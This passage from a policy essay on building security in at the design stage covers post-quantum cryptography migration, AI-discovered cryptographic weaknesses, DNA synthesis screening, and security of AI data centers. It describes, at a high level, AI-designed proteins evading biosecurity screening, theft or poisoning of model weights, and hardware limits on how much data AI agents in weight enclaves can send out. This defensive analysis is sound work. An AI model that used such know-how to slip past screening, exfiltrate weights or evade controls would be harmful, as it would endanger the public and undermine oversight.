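Signatures don't have this problem, because a forger needs a quantum computer by the time somebody checks the signature. Key exchange is therefore more urgent, even though signatures may take longer to replace.

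The mathematician Michele Mosca put the urgency into an inequality. Data is at risk if

x + y > z,

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the migration will take, and z is the number of years until someone can break the current encryption.

A hospital might need to keep its records secret for 10 years, take 8 years to migrate to new encryption, and expect quantum computers to break its current encryption in 15 years. Because 10 + 8 is more than 15, some of its records will be at risk. Records it sends today are safe because they stop being sensitive in year 10, but those it sends under the old encryption after year 5 must stay secret beyond year 15. The records at risk are therefore those sent under the old encryption in the last three years of the migration, and the hospital could protect them by finishing in five years.

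If new research cuts the estimate from 15 years to 10, the shortfall grows from three years to eight. Everything the hospital sends during the migration is then at risk, and only an immediate switch would prevent that. If the estimate fell to 7 years, some records the hospital had already sent would also be at risk, and no migration could protect those from an eavesdropper who had kept a copy.

The inequality uses a single number for z, although nobody knows its value. An organization that plans for the most likely date will be late about half the time, so it makes sense to plan for an early but plausible one. The inequality also leaves out the downsides of hurrying, which matter for an organization whose more pressing problem is stolen passwords.

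### Fewer qubits, earlier deadlines

Estimates of when quantum computers will be able to break public-key cryptography depend partly on how large the machines must be. Qubits make frequent errors, so a machine needs many physical qubits to store one reliable qubit. In 2012 researchers thought breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney of Google and the Swedish cryptographer Martin Ekerå lowered the estimate to 20 million in 2019, for a computation lasting eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered it to fewer than one million, for a computation lasting less than a week. Google researchers estimated in March 2026 that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes.

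The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA fell by a factor of about 1,000 in 13 years. The latest drop came entirely from better algorithms and error correction, since Gidney assumed hardware of the same quality as in 2019. An organization that tracked only hardware would have missed it. Quantum computers were still far too small to break RSA, though, and Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, had 105 qubits.

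The official US forecast has barely changed since 2024, when OMB told Congress that no machine able to break current encryption was known to exist, but that progress might yield one "in the coming decade". OMB director Vought (2026) repeated the sentence almost word for word in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, but he expanded the data that agencies should protect first. In 2024 they were to give priority to systems with data that would still be sensitive in 2035, and Vought changed the year to 2030.

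The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for the replacement algorithms, known as post-quantum cryptography, in August 2024. These algorithms run on ordinary computers, but their designers believe quantum computers cannot break them. ML-KEM establishes keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly, and Vought recommended it as a fallback in case the lattice-based algorithms are broken.

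In November 2024, NIST proposed discouraging the weaker forms of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 and forbidding all forms in federal systems after 2035. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a White House executive order of June 22, set earlier dates for the most important systems. National security systems have their own rules, and Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA is using purchasing to speed up their transition.

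| Date | US systems | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases for national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms |
| December 31, 2030 | Civilian agencies' high-value and high-impact systems | Post-quantum key establishment |
| December 31, 2030 | Certain federal contractors, under a rule still to be proposed | NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones |
| December 31, 2031 | Civilian agencies' high-value and high-impact systems | Post-quantum signatures |
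| 2035 | Civilian agencies' remaining systems | Full migration, depending on risk and available products |

Only the purchasing rule is strictly a design-phase requirement, because it applies before the government buys the product. The other dates mostly govern systems already in use. Some companies have also moved their own deadlines earlier. Google now aims for 2029, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had moved theirs from several years away to the first half of 2027.

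### The retrofit so far

In 2024, OMB gave a rough order-of-magnitude estimate of about $7.1 billion for migrating the federal government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography between 2025 and 2035. The estimate excludes national security systems and privately owned systems. Nobody has worked out what the same protection would have cost when engineers first designed these systems, so we can't tell from the estimate how much an earlier start would have saved.

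Engineers in the 1980s could have made public-key algorithms easy to replace, even though they could hardly have chosen today's quantum-resistant ones. Shor's result was still years away. Robert McEliece had proposed a scheme in 1978 that still resists quantum attack, but its keys were impractically large for the computers of the time.

The retrofit has gone quickly where replacement is easy. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic reaching its network used post-quantum key exchange. Most of these users had done nothing to switch, because their browsers update automatically and a few companies control the software at both ends of many connections. But Cloudflare found much lower support on the servers behind its network, and websites had hardly begun to replace the signatures that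 prove their identity.

One reason signatures are harder to replace is that post-quantum signatures are larger. A common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes and SLH-DSA signatures range from about 8,000 to 50,000. A laptop can handle these sizes, but a smart card or an industrial sensor may not have enough memory or bandwidth.

Other devices could run the new algorithms but have no way to receive them. OMB warned that some hardware and software, "both modern and legacy", has cryptography that nobody can change. One such system can delay upgrades to others, because an upgraded computer may be unable to connect to an old one. A similar dependence on other people's upgrades has slowed the effort to secure internet routing. Vought told agencies to prioritize replacing or shutting down systems that cannot migrate. According to Matishak and Martin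 (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA suggested larger versions of existing algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot be upgraded yet. Longer keys make an attack harder, but Shor's algorithm would still break them.

The same difficulty is clearest in a root of trust whose public key nobody can rewrite. If an attacker later uses a quantum computer to derive the matching private key, the manufacturer cannot replace the pair, and the attacker can sign firmware that the device will accept for as long as it operates. A satellite or a power-grid controller may stay in service for 20 years, so its designers have to choose a quantum-resistant signature scheme before they build it or find a safe way to replace the key later.

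### Making algorithms replaceable

Cryptographic agility is the ability to switch algorithms with little disruption. A programmer who writes "use RSA" in 400 places has to find and change all 400 to switch algorithms. Vought recommended that programs read the choice of algorithm from a configuration file, so that an administrator can change it without a new version of the software. The systems that store and manage keys must also handle the new types of keys, and an organization needs an inventory of where it uses cryptography. OMB found that automated tools miss some uses, so agencies also have to search by hand every year.

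Communicating systems need a way to agree on an algorithm. Under TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web connections, a browser tells the server which methods it supports and the server picks one. During the migration, many browsers offer a hybrid, in which the browser and server establish one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then mix both into the final key. If they do this properly, an attacker has to break both methods.

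Hybrids proved useful before the standards were finished. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a candidate called SIKE on real web traffic, always paired with an elliptic curve. Three years later, two researchers broke SIKE with an ordinary computer in about an hour, but the elliptic curve had protected the test traffic. NIST was still considering SIKE when it was broken, after years of expert review, which is a good argument against building any new algorithm permanently into hardware.

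Agility also creates weaknesses, because a system that can switch to a better algorithm can often switch to a worse one. In a downgrade attack, an attacker who controls the connection interferes with the negotiation so that both sides settle on an old, weak algorithm. American export rules in the 1990s led companies to include deliberately weak encryption in their products, and many servers still accepted it in 2015, when researchers showed that an attacker could force connections to use it. The remedy is to remove old algorithms as well as add new ones. Vought advised agencies to make sure they can restrict devices to acceptable algorithms.

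Each extra option also adds code that has to be written and tested and may contain errors, which goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's economy of mechanism. Vought called hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". WireGuard, a popular program for private networks, deliberately omits negotiation and uses one fixed set of algorithms. An attacker therefore cannot force a connection onto a weaker algorithm, but if one of the algorithms fails, everybody must install a new version. This works well when users can update quickly, but it would be a poor choice for a device that nobody can update or a network whose members cannot all upgrade at once.

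Cryptographic agility also cannot protect data that an eavesdropper has already copied. It shortens the time a migration takes, which is y in Mosca's inequality and the only one of the three numbers that an engineer can do much to change.

### What AI models found in 2026

Planners had assumed that z, the time until current public-key cryptography can be broken, depended on progress in quantum hardware. In 2026 AI models began finding weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography, and such a discovery could shorten z with no hardware advance to warn planners.

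Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. They had also found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

The cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already choosing new algorithms and AI could expose the bad ones before people came to rely on them (reprinted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers depend on. In his post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), he also explained that some of these findings are hard to check. Anyone can run a complete attack and see whether it works, but for a subtle improvement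 even a computer-checked proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

On November 30, Anthropic published papers on structured lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The results concern future quantum computers and pose no practical danger to either standard, but the company said the work left it "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, wrote more harshly in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main replacements were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", though he accepted that the method was probably impractical even on a large quantum computer. The papers did not weaken schemes that use unstructured lattices, and hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA do not depend on lattices.

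Two days later, the NSA and two other US federal cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin reported. The agencies said these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. It warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement". Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible.

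The announcements caused some confusion, partly because they came so soon after the lattice papers. The agencies did not name the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said he had received a briefing and people should assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Outside experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called for faster migration where data or systems are sensitive and a "measured approach" for most other users.

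On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI explained that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies had promptly told the government, and they agreed with the agencies that the public faced no immediate threat. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. They are also strengthening the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

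Secrecy gives defenders time, but it forces almost everyone else to act on a warning they cannot examine. A bank deciding how much to spend on migration in 2027 does not know which of its systems are affected or how soon an attack might become practical. It can still do work that would be useful in any case, such as making an inventory and replacing the systems that protect long-lived secrets. Hybrids look more attractive after these events, because both the old and the new algorithms are now under some suspicion.

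In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Shafi Goldwasser (2026), who won the Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography, supported careful disclosure and close coordination with security agencies but argued against slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived serious attempts to break it, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. She also argued that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. Her argument is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which her essay mentions, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

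Goldwasser's case is strongest for systems that can be updated, because their owners gain more from an early warning than an attacker does. If a device's cryptography can't be changed, the owner's only response to a warning may be to buy a new device, while a leak would help the attacker at once. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their statement and said they had tightened security around their most capable models. Anyone who stole one of those models could use it to look for the same weaknesses.

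## Screening built into DNA synthesis

Laboratories can order genes online. A researcher sends a company the gene's sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Vaccine and drug developers depend on this service, but someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus could also use it. Many companies therefore check what an order contains and who placed it before they make anything.

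A company that makes DNA in its own factory can improve its screening at any time. But some laboratories now own benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on site, and the manufacturer has to build screening into these machines before selling them. As with cryptography, security depends heavily on whether anyone can update the protection once it is in use.

### Why synthesis is a good place to stop misuse

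A DNA synthesizer makes short strands by adding chemical building blocks one at a time, and technicians can join these strands into longer ones. The maximum length has grown over the decades, and researchers can now assemble the whole genomes of some bacteria and viruses. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 made the potential for misuse clear, and private companies were developing screening software by the mid-2000s.

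In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) recall another warning from 2006, when a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. They describe synthesis as the main chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical genetic material. Anyone can copy a sequence file, and AI tools can help design new sequences, but a file cannot infect anybody. The think tank IFP adds that an order reveals both the requested sequence and the customer. A company can stop a suspicious order before shipping it and report the customer to the police.

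A buyer who got past screening would still need skill and equipment to turn the DNA into a working pathogen. Screening is therefore one of several obstacles, but it comes early and places very little burden on most legitimate customers.

### Checking an order

The company's software first compares the sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA and the protein it would produce, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

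Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so some resemblance to a dangerous sequence is normal. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes a common rule, which is to search a comprehensive database for the closest match to the ordered sequence. The software flags the order if that match is a sequence of concern and clears the order if not. The list of sequences of concern used to cover mainly pathogens and toxins that governments already regulated. In a Federal Register (2023) notice, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) called for adding other sequences that could make an organism more harmful.

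The company also checks that the customer and their institution exist, that the customer works there, and that the stated purpose makes sense. These checks matter because the same sequence can be innocent or alarming depending on who orders it. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to buy part of a dangerous virus.

A person therefore reviews each flagged order. The reviewer looks at the match and may ask the customer for an explanation or contact the institution's biosafety officer. The company fills the order if the answers are satisfactory; otherwise it refuses and tells the authorities. It also keeps records so that investigators can later find out who ordered what.

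### A check in the factory and a check in the machine

When a company screens orders centrally, the software runs on computers that customers never touch, and a single update applies to every later order. Think Global Health compares this to cloud computing, where a few large providers can fix a flaw quickly for all their customers. Specialist companies are also better able to judge a doubtful sequence than a laboratory that makes DNA only occasionally.

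A benchtop machine gives up much of this in exchange for speed and independence. Labmate Online's *New partnerships expand access to on-demand DNA synthesis* (2026) reports that DNA Script has signed distributors for its machine in Latin America, Japan and South Korea. The machine makes short single strands of DNA in hours, so a laboratory doesn't have to wait for an overseas supplier.

Benchtop DNA synthesizers also change the threat model. A customer trying to deceive a mail-order company has to do so from outside, while the owner of a benchtop machine can keep it in a private room indefinitely, where nobody else sees what it makes. The designer has to assume that the person the screening is meant to stop may be operating the machine.

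The safest default is for a DNA synthesizer to make nothing until a screening system has approved that particular job. This applies two of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation. The synthesis hardware must be unable to run without that approval, because a user could dismiss an on-screen warning and continue. The machine should also be tamper-resistant, so that opening or altering it disables it or at least leaves evidence.

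The update mechanism also needs to be secure. The list of sequences of concern changes as scientists learn more, so a machine with a fixed list screens less effectively every year. But someone could use the update mechanism to install a weaker check, so the machine needs signed updates and a root of trust from the start.

A DNA synthesizer must also identify its users. The manufacturer can vet the buyer, but a university's synthesizer may have dozens of users, and the university may eventually sell it. Individual accounts with a secure login, together with a record of each job, serve roughly the same purpose as customer verification at companies that sell DNA by mail order.

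Designers also have to choose where the comparison takes place. If the machine sends each sequence to a central service, the service can keep its list current and hidden from users. But the machine then needs a network connection, and a drug company may not want to send its unpublished designs outside the company. Cryptographic methods can reduce the confidentiality problem by letting the service check a sequence without reading it. Screening inside the machine avoids both problems but puts the software and the list in the owner's possession.

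Screening is hardest to add to machines already sold. A manufacturer can send new software to a machine that has a connection and a secure way to install it, but other machines may need new hardware or replacement. Manufacturers may have some leverage over owners whose machines need proprietary chemicals or regular servicing, but they have much less once a machine has passed to a new owner.

### The Science study of October 2025

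In 2023, researchers at Microsoft realized that the screening software used by major DNA suppliers often missed AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. Software that looks for resemblance to a natural protein may clear an AI-designed version that resembles it less closely but may still do the same thing.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, measured how well screening software detects AI-designed imitations of dangerous proteins and helped to improve it. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity*, they used three open-source AI models to generate 76,080 sequences for possible imitations of 72 natural "proteins of concern", mostly toxins and a few viral proteins. They then sent the sequences to four developers of screening software.

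The researchers did not make the proteins. They used OpenFold, an AI tool that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, to estimate which imitations were likely to work. Many probably would not have worked. The results therefore show how well the screening software recognized suspicious designs but not how many of those designs were dangerous.

The tools initially failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences, and their performance varied. The developers then wrote patches. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the patched tools detected an average of 97 percent of the imitations that seemed most likely to work.

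An attack's chance of success could be lower than 3 percent, because a real customer would also have to pass the identity check and the protein might do nothing. It could also be higher, because the figure is an average over a test set and an attacker would not choose sequences at random. Toxins do not spread from person to person, so most of the proteins tested could not by themselves cause a catastrophe that threatens human survival. The study is still relevant to that larger danger because the same software screens orders for viral DNA.

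The team handled the flaw much as computer security researchers would. It privately warned federal biosecurity experts and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members agree to screen, and published only after the patches were ready. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a neutral organization in Geneva, holds the most sensitive data and decides which researchers may see it. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports a harder test by the same team, in which two of the four patched tools performed robustly and upgrades improved the other two.

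This is good evidence that a retrofit can work. The original designers had not planned for AI-designed proteins, yet a few developers greatly improved detection without replacing equipment or requiring customers to do anything. However, this success depended on central screening. If the software had been installed in thousands of machines that could not receive updates, the patch would have helped only buyers of new machines. James Diggans, who co-wrote the study and chairs the IGSC, stressed the need for several layers of control. AIChE notes that some companies already sell benchtop equipment that can work from an AI-generated design with "no gatekeeper required".

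### The law at the end of 2026

Screening has been voluntary for most of its history, including under the first HHS guidance, issued in 2010. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024) lists the duties of companies that made benchtop machines, including issuing a public or written statement of compliance, reporting suspicious orders and taking steps to ensure cybersecurity.

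The framework was to take effect in stages, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes. Suppliers must screen every order above a short minimum length with a system that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of concern and test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains.

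The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop machines. The new policy also covers their use. A machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, and it may work offline only under conditions that NIST has verified. This is a design-phase security requirement because a manufacturer has to build the block into the machine before a federally funded laboratory may buy it.

The penalties apply mainly to buyers. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. False statements may also bring liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, three and a half years after the first framework.

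The policy's largest gap is that privately funded laboratories may still buy synthetic DNA from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Agencies are supposed to carry out the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but nothing enforces this.

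Another gap is that the policy applies only to new synthesizers, while many older ones are already in laboratories. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, attributes this point to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but does not require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly.

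| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | Benchtop machines | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework (2024) | Replaced | Recipients of federal life-science funding and their suppliers | Sale covered | Condition of funding; suppliers vouched for themselves |
| US national policy (2026) | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and their suppliers | New machines must refuse unauthorized jobs | Loss of funding; testing by NIST |
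| EU Biotech Act | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Must have built-in screening | Audits; fines of up to 5 percent of global annual revenue |
| UK guidance (2024) | Published | Suppliers and users | Covered | None; voluntary |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Stalled | Suppliers | Regulators could set rules | Offenses for breaking the rules |

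Only Congress can easily close the American gaps. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, which Mehta and Hopkins call the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier and every manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, and that requires the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year. Both bills will lapse if they aren't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

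The bills have unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter asking for mandatory screening. The think tank FAI, which helped organize the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would go further than current American policy because it covers suppliers whoever their customers are. It would also require suppliers to report suspicious transactions (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*). The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* sets out what responsible suppliers should do, including those that sell benchtop machines,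 but they are not legally required to follow it.

ISO 20688-2, an international standard for screening DNA synthesis orders, has existed since 2024. Zakaria and colleagues describe it as the first globally negotiated technical standard of its kind. It gives companies and regulators in different countries a common reference, but no country has to adopt it.

### Costs, false alarms and companies that do not screen

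Some critics worry that mandatory screening would burden small companies and protect large ones, which can more easily afford compliance staff. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) replies that several screening programs are free and that many companies already screen voluntarily. Even with free software, though, someone has to be paid to investigate flagged orders. To address the critics' concern, Mehta and Hopkins suggest public standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small companies would not need their own specialists. Zakaria and colleagues cite studies of Britain and the EU in which the expected cost of doing nothing was much higher than the cost of screening. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed chance of a rare disaster, which nobody knows well.

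False alarms are a more persistent problem. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders, one of which is dangerous, and its software catches that one but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers must then clear about 1,000 harmless orders to find the dangerous one. This delays legitimate researchers, and reviewers who have seen hundreds of false alarms may stop looking closely. Many false alarms come from harmless genes that belong to a regulated organism. "Beyond sequence similarity" favors software that predicts a sequence's function as well as its origin, which could reduce false alarms and also catch unfamiliar threats. Until that software is reliable, good customer records can help reviewers clear orders from known laboratories quickly.

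False alarms are a bigger problem for benchtop machines, because their main selling point is speed. A scientist who expects DNA by the afternoon will not want to wait two days for a reviewer, and a manufacturer whose machine often refuses harmless jobs may lose sales to competitors whose machines don't. Regulators therefore have a good reason to set the same rule for all manufacturers.

The same competition affects mail-order companies. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that skips it can be cheaper and faster. IBBIS counted more than 700 suppliers worldwide and found public evidence of screening at only 69. Some of the others may screen without saying so, but any company that does not screen makes screening at the rest less effective. A promise to screen also does not guarantee adequate screening. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which most of the suppliers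 approached, including members of the IGSC, shipped material that should have received closer scrutiny. This result supports the new American policy of testing suppliers instead of accepting their word.

The funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want 90 percent of suppliers to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. They would keep criminals uncertain about which companies might let an order through. This departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, but it is reasonable while some companies have weak checks, because publishing a company's failures would direct criminals to it before it could improve.

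National rules could also split the market. Companies in strict countries might lose business to companies elsewhere, and a supplier that sells in several countries might have to follow several different lists. Mehta and Hopkins think the size of the American market would limit this split, because American buyers account for about 30 to 40 percent of purchases worldwide and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to screen. They estimate that a US requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Major Chinese suppliers such as BGI have already joined the IGSC, although China has no national screening rule.

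Many DNA suppliers in poorer countries have no screening rules to follow and little money for compliance. Zakaria and colleagues warn that these companies may give up on screening altogether if standards start too high, so they recommend starting with basic sequence and identity checks, using free tools, and adding more demanding checks later. This is sensible for mail-order companies, which can tighten their checks every year, but it suits benchtop machines less well. A machine sold with only a basic check may keep that check for as long as it runs, unless its maker also built in a secure way to replace it.

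## Planning AI data centers to resist attack by states

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips that a company uses to train AI models or run them for users. It may also store a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Companies are building these centers very fast, and some analysts expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to pass a trillion dollars by 2027, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*.

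A finished data center is even harder to change than a DNA synthesizer. Engineers can install new software overnight, but they can't easily shield the walls, reroute the cables or replace the chips. Keeping out the most capable states may depend on the walls, cables and chips, so designers have to decide how much protection a center needs before they know how powerful the models inside it will be.

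### What an attacker would want

A state that steals a model's weights avoids most of the cost of developing the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would need only enough computing power to run the copy and a description of the model's structure, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. The thief could use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

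Research secrets are valuable too, and they are harder to protect than model weights. Weights fill terabytes of storage, and most users need only the model's answers. But an engineer can memorize a model's design, and many colleagues need to know the design to do their jobs. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues conclude that protecting such knowledge from highly capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

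An attacker might also want to sabotage a rival's model. They could poison the training data to give the model a hidden flaw, or attack the data center's power or cooling to stop training. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, notes that hardware in these centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Careful sabotage might therefore pass for an ordinary fault.

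All of this becomes more valuable if AI models take over AI research. A stolen model could then help the thief build better ones, and a sabotaged model could corrupt the models it develops.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. They estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and defined five security levels based on which attackers a system at each level should stop.

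| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations, of which the top states can run more than 100 a year | 4 |
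| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most | 8 |

The definition of SL5 is worded more cautiously than the others. A system at a lower level "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers.

An SL5 attacker has the equivalent of about 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* lists hackers, saboteurs, surveillance and logistics specialists, and human intelligence agents among these experts. The budget understates the threat because a state can also reuse tools and access that it spent decades acquiring for other purposes.

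The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

### The draft standard for SL5

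The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its members include security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. In March 2026 the group published version 0.1 of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard adds requirements to those in NIST's general catalog of security controls, and no company has to follow it.

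The draft covers only measures with long lead times, which Thiergart and colleagues say "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". The plan is for a company to complete this work in advance so that it can reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The company would train and study its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Offices and data centers in different cities could share this network through encrypted links, but every site would have to meet the same building rules. Traffic on each link would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose it.

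A company has to plan for isolation early because it determines what a data center can be used for. Engineers on an isolated network can't download code and data directly from the internet, so a center designed to rely on downloads would need new systems for bringing them in. The network also can't serve the public, so a company that sells access to a protected model needs another way to serve its customers.

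This network contains smaller areas called weight enclaves, which hold the machines that need direct access to the weights. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave. Every program must pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it can run there. AI models in the enclave can design experiments, but these run elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few privileges. This keeps the most sensitive area small enough to check thoroughly, which was also the aim of Anderson's reference monitor.

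Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, so the owner needs to know before construction roughly how large its biggest protected model will be and whether one site can provide enough space and power for it.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The draft's last line of defense against theft is a limit on how much data can leave an enclave each second. Hardware must enforce it, because an intruder who took over a computer could change a software setting. The limit works because the model's weights are much larger than the answers it normally sends out, so even an undetected intruder would need a long time to copy the weights.

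Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabit per second. Both numbers are illustrative, since the draft leaves each company to set a limit that suits its models and the threats it faces. A byte is 8 bits, so the time to copy the file is

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8) ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 185 days. The table shows the effect of higher limits, assuming that an English word takes up about 6 bytes.

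| Outbound limit (illustrative) | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Text that can leave each second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 20,000 words |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 200,000 words |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 2 million words |
| 10,000 megabits per second | 27 minutes | 200 million words |

The lowest limit would barely affect a team of human researchers, who could not read the 20,000 words a second it allows. Automated research needs more bandwidth. If 10,000 AI agents each sent out 50 words a second, they would need 24 megabits per second, enough for a thief to copy the weights in about eight days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data, such as removing the model's written reasoning from its answers or combining results inside the enclave.

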